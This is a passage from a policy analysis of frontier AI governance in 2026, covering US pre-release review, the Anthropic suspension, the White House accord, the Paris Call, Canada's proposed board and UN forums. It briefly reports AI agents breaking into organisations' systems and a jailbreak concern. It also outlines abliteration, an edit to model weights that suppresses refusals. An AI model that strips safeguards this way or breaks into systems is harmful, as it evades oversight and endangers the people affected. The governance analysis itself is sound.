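The AI Office also needs enough experts to check what companies tell it. The Code's chairs wanted the office to have 100 staff in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall, and pointed out that UK AISI had recruited leading specialists with higher pay and faster hiring. Uuk describes a letter to EU leaders in which three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers noted that the strictest duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results and use of computing power.

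The AI Board and the Scientific Panel are two of the three bodies that advise on the Act. The Board consists of representatives of the member states and held its tenth meeting on 18 November 2026. The Panel consists of independent experts, with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. It can formally alert the AI Office to a model that it suspects of posing a concrete risk across the EU, and signatories to the Code must consider information it gives them when they identify risks.

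The Advisory Forum brings companies and civil society into the work. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members elected two co-chairs for two years: Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe for non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese firm Starkdata for commercial ones. This gives the two sides equal standing in the leadership, which they did not have when the Code was written. The Forum is considering AI agents or AI companions as its next subject. It can advise the Commission, but only the Commission decides whether a developer has broken the rules.

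## The US pre-release review of 2026

In the summer of 2026, the US government took two months to write a procedure for reviewing new models. It showed the procedure to a group of companies but did not publish it, whereas about 1,000 people could comment on the EU's Code of Practice. Because the United States hosts most of the leading developers, its decisions affect which models foreigners can use and which models other governments can test. Nothing in the agreements it had joined, including the Hiroshima Code and the Network, could stop it from acting alone.

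### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. He had put off signing in May because he disliked parts of the text and did not want to hold back American companies competing with China. An earlier draft reportedly allowed a voluntary review of up to 90 days, while people in the industry wanted about two weeks, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The final version allows up to 30 days.

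The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the review. Security agencies build classified benchmarks that measure how well models carry out advanced cyber operations, and set the threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify. The developer of such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The government and the developer together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

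The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's review could begin on 1 September.

A threshold based on ability can catch dangerous models that the compute thresholds in California and the EU could miss. But developers have to ask the government whether a model exceeds a classified threshold, while they can check a compute threshold themselves by counting training operations. The benchmarks also cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

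The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety to security. It warns that major developers may decline to take part, that the criteria may be too narrow, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about models on federal systems could also attract attackers.

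The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt.

Some of the order's tasks resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the new policy but accused the administration of having "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026). The administration had dismantled less than Warner suggested, since CAISI had kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers. However, the order gives CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role and puts the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge.

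### The directive on Anthropic's models

Anthropic launched Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model for general use, a week after Trump signed the order. Three days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to suspend access to both models "by any foreign national", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. The directive also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. To avoid compliance problems, Anthropic suspended both models for all customers.

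The government cited national security. It also disagreed with Anthropic about a perceived jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, that adversaries might exploit.

Lutnick used export controls, which an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls a strained legal basis. The government might instead have classified the models as controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded in May 2025.

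The models were still suspended when G7 leaders met the following week. The Congressional Research Service did not say in its 9 July account whether access had returned. Foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models was limited again in September, when the company offered Mythos 5.1 only to some American organisations.

OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI called this the best way to work towards wider access, but did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

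The order's review procedure did not yet exist when the government intervened in these two releases. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) noted that the administration had not published the standards or definitions it would apply. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as PYMNTS reported. He blamed the administration's dismissive attitude to AI risks, which he said had left it without preparatory work or the experts it needed.

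### Evian and the "trusted partners"

The G7 summit at Evian-les-Bains in France ended on 17 June with a working lunch on deploying AI safely and quickly. The Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) lists the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the guests, along with those of six smaller developers from the other G7 countries.

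The suspension had alarmed America's allies. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, took it as a reason to "build out and diversify". Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said that losing access to advanced models could leave Europe or Canada "in an extremely vulnerable position".

The G7 leaders promised closer ties on AI and discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Trump's order uses the same term for those who receive a model after the American government, but it mentions no allied government among them. RUSI reports that the leaders did not discuss the directive and that the meeting produced nothing conclusive. News emerged, however, that the White House and Anthropic were working on a framework for judging how serious a flaw in a model is. The G7 had negotiated a code for developers three years earlier, but this time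 one member and one company were apparently left to settle a question that affected users in all the other member countries.

### A framework behind closed doors

The order's deadline for the framework was 1 August. On 4 August the White House reviewed the finished text with industry staff. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies present. Companies that were not invited did not learn what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

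Most of what is known comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to their accounts in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, it limits employees' access to a model, keeps the model in a high-security environment and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from across the administration take part, and no single office is in charge. Companies at the meetings were reportedly told they should submit models as close to release as possible.

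Testing a nearly finished model gives results that apply to what customers will use, but it leaves the developer little time to fix serious problems. A company three weeks from launch will find it easier to add a filter than to retrain the model.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Yet review before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them. The exclusion spares small developers and researchers a process designed for large companies. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration fears a few companies dominating closed AI more than it fears Chinese competition. Joseph Hoefer, of an American lobbying firm, argues that a voluntary scheme was never going to reach Chinese developers of open models anyway.

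Critics on both sides of American politics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued in June that the order set up an involuntary system of advance approval, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

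The critics overstate the order's legal effect, since it created no licence and a company may still refuse the review. But they have a point in practice, because any company that refuses knows what happened to Anthropic. And when a company complies with an informal request, as OpenAI did, there is no formal decision for a court to overturn. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the result as a series of interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules.

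On the day of the August meetings, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk to national security, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026).

### The request to keep models from British testers

In September the dispute extended to UK AISI. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request became public on 24 September. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, and said it was working with the government to widen access to domestic and international partners.

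A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy was fairly recent. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it.

The US still accepted some international cooperation. In the same week, it agreed with China to set up a channel for handling incidents involving AI.

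On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped its request and that developers could again give the British institute early access. In the report carried by The Straits Times, Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's representatives, Anthropic or OpenAI. Two days later Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework itself prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

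### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's terms, and the table compares the accord with earlier commitments.

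| Clause | What the companies agreed | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking systems in unintended ways | Hiroshima Code, Action 1: identify and reduce similar risks |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | Hiroshima Code, Action 5, in part: policies for managing risks |
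| External audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Illinois's yearly audit, from 2028 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | No direct match in the Hiroshima or Seoul texts |
| Shared standards | Meet regularly to establish standards and best practices | Hiroshima Code, Action 10: help to develop technical standards |
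| Later legislation | Accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law | The Hiroshima Code's description of itself as a stopgap |

The four layers resemble risk controls at large banks, where one team manages a risk, others check its work, and the board oversees them all. This could be an improvement at a company whose safety staff cannot get the attention of its directors. But an auditor needs a standard to audit against, and the reported terms set no level of risk at which a company must stop, so a company with lenient controls could pass. The terms also set no duty to publish what the auditor finds.

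Meta and xAI had not taken part in the Hiroshima reports, and Meta had refused to sign the EU Code of Practice. The White House got both to accept outside audits, at least formally. That may reflect Trump's influence over American companies, or how little the accord required. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

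Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, was more positive, arguing that companies also need room to innovate on safety and security.

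Companies sometimes halt a release when no law requires it. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, though the accord's reported terms would not have required it to.

Trump had also suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the companies. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. On 9 October the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters took this as a sign that Trump's opposition to binding requirements might be weakening.

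### Testing bills in Congress

On the day of the signing, Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the request failed without showing whether a majority supported the bill. The Senate then left Washington, and Warner expected it to stay away until after the November elections.

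Members of Congress had already proposed several ways to make testing compulsory. In July, Senator Mark Warner announced a bill that would require government testing of frontier models before deployment and set up voluntary incident reporting, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains that under Warner's Secure AI Act, a developer would have to give the government access to its model, but would not need approval to release it or have to fix the problems that testers found. The NSA's director would only share guidance.

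S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, is much stricter. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers could not deploy their systems without taking part, and violations would cost $1 million per day. The bill also counts an open-source release as deployment, so it would cover the models that the White House framework excludes.

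Two later drafts would override state laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft from June, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would also let the federal government block unsafe models. That power would be stronger than any in the state laws. But at the end of the month, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

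### What the framework took from earlier international work

The White House framework partly overlaps with the Hiroshima Code and the testing methods agreed by the Network, but it has a different purpose.

| | White House framework | Hiroshima Code | The Network's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | The most advanced systems, with no fixed threshold | Any model an evaluator can test with automated benchmarks |
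| Subject of tests | Advanced cyber capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and other risks | Whatever the benchmark measures, but not agents or safeguards |
| Testers | American officials | The company and independent outsiders | Organisations other than the developer |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Several checkpoints, especially before deployment | No set time |
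| Publication | Benchmarks classified, terms unpublished | A transparency report for each significant release | Enough detail for others to repeat the test |
| After a bad result | No power in the order to block release | The company decides | Not covered |

The order names neither the G7 nor the Network. The framework and the Hiroshima Code both call for secure testing environments, but any agency handling a dangerous model would want a secure environment anyway. The framework's logs record who used a model, to prevent theft or misuse, while the Network wants logs that help others understand a score.

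The classified benchmarks could still have included some of the Network's methods, because the order required the agencies to consult NIST, whose draft on automated benchmarks is the basis for much of the Network's guidance. But if NIST's advice shaped the tests, the influence would have come from an American agency, not from the Network.

The best-documented precedents are also American: NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Biden's revoked order. Everything in the published order and the reported terms can be explained without an international source.

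### The case for testing at home first

American officials wanted to secure the country's own systems before companies shared new models with partners. This is reasonable because a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful to an attacker as soon as the attacker gets it, and each additional copy or user gives thieves another chance to steal it. A few weeks' head start lets agencies look for and repair flaws in their own networks. The order also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate scanning and distribute patches.

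There are also good reasons to keep the benchmark questions secret. A developer that knows them can train its model on the answers, a problem the Network warns about in its own guidance. Publishing the questions could also show attackers which techniques the government considers most dangerous.

But these reasons support giving American officials a short head start more than giving them exclusive access before release. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, so a flaw in it is just as urgent in Britain. Different testers also find different problems. If American officials have a nearly finished model for 30 days and its developer then releases it quickly, British testers may have only days to find whatever the Americans missed.

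### Why other countries can't rely on a secret review

A government can accept another country's test result only if it knows roughly what the test measured, how hard the testers tried and what result they considered acceptable. The WTO's rule on foreign test results follows the same logic. The American framework gives outsiders none of this information.

If an American company releases a new model after the review period, a regulator in Japan can't tell whether the model scored below the threshold, scored above it but had good safeguards, or never went through the review. The regulator would have to repeat the evaluation, and could do so only if the company gave it access.

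RUSI objects that the American threshold is classified and that outsiders cannot see the criteria. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to a model, but under published legal powers. RUSI does not object to governments testing models before release, and it accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving some users access before others.

The administration could address part of this complaint without revealing its test questions. It could disclose which kinds of ability it tests, how it sets the threshold and whether each model went through the review. It could also share more with close allies in confidence, as intelligence agencies already do. The United States may be doing some of this privately, but that would help only the governments it chose to include.

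RUSI expects other countries to look for alternatives. In the month of the suspension, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, and British companies announced a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Building a frontier model is expensive, so many countries may prefer open models that they can download and keep. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the American framework does not cover such models.

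## The Paris Call, the proposed Technology Stability Board and the United Nations

In autumn 2026, several governments tried to agree on something firmer than the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments. AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems over the summer, and the United States was deciding alone who could use its companies' strongest models. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for compulsory testing before release. Seven weeks later, a smaller group of governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which has weaker testing provisions. Canada also wants a permanent international board, but nobody has set one up yet.

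### From "mandatory" to "as appropriate"

The September statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), makes one request each to companies, to governments and regional organisations, and to the members of the United Nations. Its signatories include Germany, Spain, Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States, China, France, Japan or the United Kingdom. No company signed, so the firms that would be tested did not have to accept the wording.

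The Paris Call names this statement as part of its groundwork, along with the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments, the G7's AI meeting at Evian and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September. None of these created a binding rule on releasing models. The list leaves out the EU's AI Act and Code of Practice, which contain the most detailed release rules of any text backed by several governments.

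| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by outsiders | "Mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Evaluators' access | Enough "to assess risks" | "Consistent with existing practices and arrangements" |
| Serious incidents | Governments develop shared reporting | Signatories recognise the value of stronger reporting arrangements |
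| A new international body | UN members explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Signatories explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing reports |

The most likely reason for the softer wording is that developers had to sign the second text. The group of governments had also changed. The first six to sign in Paris were France, the host, and only five of the 20 countries behind the September statement.

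The wording seems to have still been changing on the day. The copy Canada posted calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch copies add "verification", meaning ways for outsiders to check that companies keep their promises. No later passage explains how anyone would do that.

### What the signatories promised

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains three main commitments. The first is to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on misuse, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on models that act too independently or escape human control. The signatories see a role for the Network of national institutes in making test results comparable. They set no deadline for the framework and assigned nobody to write it.

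They also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols, benchmarks and results. This goes further than the EU Code, which lets developers share most of their reports only with the regulator. By choosing a standard format, they also took a position on how far evaluation reports should follow a fixed template, which the Network had left open.

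If a company finds that its new model can break into a well-defended network, it could withhold the result as sensitive, with some justification, because the details might help an attacker. The signatories did not settle who decides what counts as sensitive, or whether the company must at least disclose that it ran the test. If each company decides for itself, the repository could end up containing mostly reassuring results.

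The clause with the most potential is in the second commitment, on responsibility. Signatories promise to ensure "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities have set or recognised. Those authorities are to oversee compliance throughout a model's life, with independent outsiders evaluating it. This adds little inside the EU, where developers must obey the AI Act anyway. It could matter more in a country like Japan, whose guidelines carry no penalties. A company that signed in Paris has promised strict compliance with whatever safety standards the Japanese government recognises, although it could argue that guidelines are not standards.

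The clause requires nothing in countries without such standards, and it leaves unclear which country's authority counts. OpenAI could cite the unpublished American framework, and a Canadian official who wanted to see more would find little support in the Paris text.

Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build "fail-safe mechanisms" to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that the European Commission is looking into happened during tests, where the AI Act may not apply, so the shutdown promise covers a possible gap in the law.

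It does not cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded, since those are outside the developer's control. For those copies, developers only "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove the safeguards, in a sentence that also stresses the benefits of open-weight development. The text mentions abliteration, a technique that finds the pattern of internal activity behind a model's refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models, both signed.

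Governments also agreed to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they recognised a need for laws that clarify who is accountable when AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Neither the Hiroshima Code nor the Seoul commitments dealt with liability. A clear liability rule might change how companies release models more than another round of pledges would, but recognising the need for one does not mean governments will soon pass it.

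The third commitment covers early warning and sharing information about incidents. It extends to "precursor signals of serious harm", such as near misses, which California's incident rules do not require developers to report. The signatories again mostly promised to strengthen existing arrangements, without agreeing on a deadline for reports or on who would receive them.

The declaration does not mention holding back a dangerous model. Five of the first ten companies to sign it in Paris had promised in Seoul to do that. Their promise formally still stands, but they did not repeat it in Paris. The declaration also sets no shared risk limits, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*,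 writes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

The Paris Call is weaker on release decisions than the Seoul text it builds on, but stronger on publication, shutdown and the role of national authorities. The effect of those stronger provisions depends on follow-up work that no specific party is required to do.

### Who signed and who stayed away

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signatories. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil society signatories were LawZero (led by Yoshua Bengio), SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French research institute Ifri.

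By the next day the Dutch government's list had grown to nine governments, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added. Four of the nine are G7 members. The list has only nine companies because it omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. It also omits all the civil society signatories, so it may be incomplete. The declaration is still open to new endorsements.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and Amazon and xAI are not on either list. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, was among about 50 people who joined the discussion, according to Stanciuc. The administration was therefore willing to take part without committing itself.

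Even a few missing companies matter, because a common evaluation framework without Google covers only part of the frontier. Their absence is hard to explain by the content of the Paris text, which contains few commitments that they had not accepted elsewhere. Google had already accepted outside evaluators by signing the EU Code, and both Google and Meta had agreed to independent audits in the White House accord six weeks earlier. The US government's decision not to sign may have influenced them more, but this is a guess.

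### Canada's proposed board

The September statement called for UN members to explore a new institution. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had already said in mid-September that a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the proposed Technology Stability Board with other G20 countries on 18 September and with G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He said the board would evaluate AI models before their release. The next day he told reporters that Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" for AI safety regulation, but suggested that the government was not taking the lead internationally, according to The Canadian Press'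 *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

The tone was more urgent by 3 December, when Solomon told a cybersecurity conference in Ottawa that countries needed to set something up very quickly, as reported by Karadeglija (2026) in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*. Carney and Solomon have both been promoting the idea abroad, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*. The board is still a proposal with one stated function, and their reported statements leave open who would belong to it, how it would vote, who would pay for it and what it could do about a dangerous model.

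Uuk reports that the civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers who wrote to EU leaders in November about enforcing the AI Act also asked the EU to back Canada's board.

### How the Financial Stability Board gets results

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. The FSB has no legal power over any bank or government, and its charter creates no legal obligations. Its members decide by consensus. The board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026) describes its work as coordinating national financial authorities and the bodies that set international standards, and promoting the policies they agree on. Its members include financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China, and it consults about 70 more through regional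 groups.

The FSB's standard on loss-absorbing capacity shows how it works. In 2013 G20 leaders wanted the largest banks to be able to fail without a public bailout. The FSB consulted on a draft and published the final standard in November 2015. Most banks on its list of the world's most important banks had to hold capital and long-term debt equal to at least 16% of their risk-weighted assets from 2019, and 18% from 2022. The US Federal Reserve adopted its own version in December 2016, and the EU legislated in 2019. The FSB reports publicly on which members have carried out its standards, and members review one another's rules.

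This works for much the same reasons as the Basel accords. The negotiators can carry out the standard at home, and a specific number and date make delay visible. Foreign regulators and lenders can also become more wary of banks from a country that lags behind.

An AI board could copy the structure, but most AI safety institutes have no power to make rules. If they represented their countries, the board would resemble the existing Network. Its members would need to be ministries or regulators with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office or Australia's planned regulator, and few countries have such a body yet.

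Testing models before release would also depart from how the FSB works. The FSB doesn't inspect banks or approve their products. National supervisors do that, and the FSB coordinates their standards. If Solomon's description holds, the board would both set standards and test models, so it would need direct access to companies' most sensitive products, which the FSB has never needed. American companies would struggle to give that access if their government objected, as the White House's September request about British testers showed.

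A board more like the FSB might be easier to create. It could agree on what a pre-deployment evaluation must cover and which results should trigger extra safeguards, leave the testing to national bodies, and publish a list of the countries that have put the standard into law. A Japanese regulator could then rely on a British test without repeating it. But the loss-absorption standard took more than five years to get from the leaders' request to the first deadline, whereas Solomon wants a board very quickly and developers replace their models every few months.

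The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has itself taken an interest in how companies release models. On 31 August it published a letter to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors from its chair, Andrew Bailey, who is also governor of the Bank of England. Bailey was most immediately concerned that frontier models would increase the risk of cyberattacks. He called on governments to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment as a priority", and on financial firms to make sure they could recover from an attack. The FSB didn't set out a release protocol in its announcement, and added only that it was considering what it could do within its mandate.

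Most finance ministries don't regulate AI developers, so the letter asks its readers for something largely outside their powers. Financial supervisors do have some influence, though, and in the EU and the UK they can already oversee technology firms that many banks depend on. Supervisors could expect banks to use only models that had passed certain tests, which would give developers a commercial reason to run those tests without a new AI law. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the FSB plans this, but it would be a more natural use of its influence than a general rule on releases.

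### What the UN bodies can decide

The UN has three forums that deal with AI at a high level, and only the Security Council can bind anyone.

| Body | Who takes part | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity | The content of its reports, which must not prescribe policy |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies, researchers and civil society also attending | Nothing binding; the co-chairs summarise the discussion |
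| Security Council | 15 countries, five of which have a veto | Measures that all UN members must carry out |

The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Like the International AI Safety Report, the panel only summarises evidence, so it gives legislators no release rules to copy. Its main advantage is that every UN member had a say in creating it, which may make its findings easier to accept for governments that took no part in the earlier report.

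The dialogue gives smaller countries a place to speak. The Assembly scheduled its meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Because every government is invited and there is no text to negotiate, the dialogue is better suited to airing disagreements than to deciding how developers should test models. Neither body covers military uses of AI.

The Security Council, by contrast, can adopt decisions that all UN members must carry out under the UN Charter. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every state to adopt and enforce laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every country to test frontier models before release or to report serious incidents. Bengio addressed the Council on 23 September, and the Paris Call counts the meeting among its foundations, but a meeting alone does not bind any country.

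On paper this is the strongest power available to any international body, and it would reach China as well as the United States. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto a resolution, so the two governments that host most of the frontier developers would both have to agree to restrict their own companies. Resolution 1540 was easier to agree on because it was aimed at terrorists and smugglers, whom no permanent member wanted to protect.

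### American objections and the EU's renewed push

The Canadian Press reported that President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in a speech at the UN the day before the Council met. The objection is partly ideological, but it also has practical arguments behind it. The United States would bear most of the cost of an international testing regime, because most of the models are American. A board with access to unreleased models would give spies and thieves another target. And a consensus body that included China could give a rival some say over when American companies launch their products.

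These arguments are strongest against a board that tests models itself. They are weaker against a board that only agrees on standards, because the United States already sits on the FSB with China and remains a member of the Network. The administration has also agreed with China on a channel for handling AI incidents. It seems more willing to make specific arrangements with individual countries than to join a body that might judge its decisions.

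The Financial Times reported in November that the EU was renewing its push for a global AI pact after the US midterm elections, according to Uuk's summary of the article. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, said that working with Congress offered a chance to discuss global governance but would take time. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

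The election may help the EU less than it hopes. Foreign policy belongs mainly to the president, so Congress can't sign an international agreement or send a delegation to a new board. Trump's term runs until January 2029. A formal treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Congress could pass a domestic testing bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

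The United Kingdom will preside over the G20 in 2027 and wants to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 may be the most promising forum for them, since it includes the United States, China and the EU, and it created the FSB. But in 2009 its members broadly agreed that banks needed stricter rules, after a banking collapse that had hurt nearly all of them, and they have no such agreement on frontier AI.

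A new American testing law could help other countries even without an international agreement. If Congress required models to be tested before release, and the criteria and results to be made public, regulators abroad would learn which American models had passed and what the tests had covered.

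## What the cases share and where they differ

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the only product of the seven cases that has survived a change of government, a new generation of models and the absence of a major country. Times in the table run from a text's adoption to its first use in national rules, unless the entry gives a different start or end point.

| Case | Who drafted it | What national rules took up | Route | Time taken | Durability tests passed |
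|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Government delegates, from an expert group's document | The definition of an AI system, in the US, the EU and South Korea among others | Copied wording | Under two years, to a US act | All three, after a revision for generative AI |
| Hiroshima Code | G7 governments, drawing on company pledges | Its text, in Japan's non-binding guidelines; probably some risks listed in the EU AI Act | Copied wording | Six months, to Japan's guidelines | Change of government; absence of Meta and xAI from the reports |
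| Seoul commitments | Unclear; 16 companies made the promises and two governments announced them | Published safety frameworks, in three US states | Company pledge made compulsory | 16 months, to California's law | Change of government, on paper |
| The Network's testing methods | Government institutes, largely from an American draft | Nothing yet | Shared testing method | 20 months from founding to the first joint guidance | Change of government, under a new name |
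| EU Code of Practice | Thirteen independent experts | All of it, as a way to comply with the AI Act | Reference in law | About a year from the call for participants to approval | Meta's refusal to sign |
| US pre-release review | The White House and federal agencies | Already national policy; no documented international source | None found | Two months from order to framework | None yet |
| Paris Call and the proposed board | Unclear | Nothing yet | None yet | Signed in November 2026 | Too early to tell |

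Governments mostly adopted the measures that demanded least of them and their companies. A definition of AI requires almost no one to change what they do. By 2025 the largest American developers were already publishing safety frameworks, so requiring them to do so changed little. Japan copied the Hiroshima Code quickly, but without penalties. The most demanding promise, to hold back a model whose risks stay too high, has been carried over only into the EU Code, under which a regulator can ask a signatory to justify its decision.

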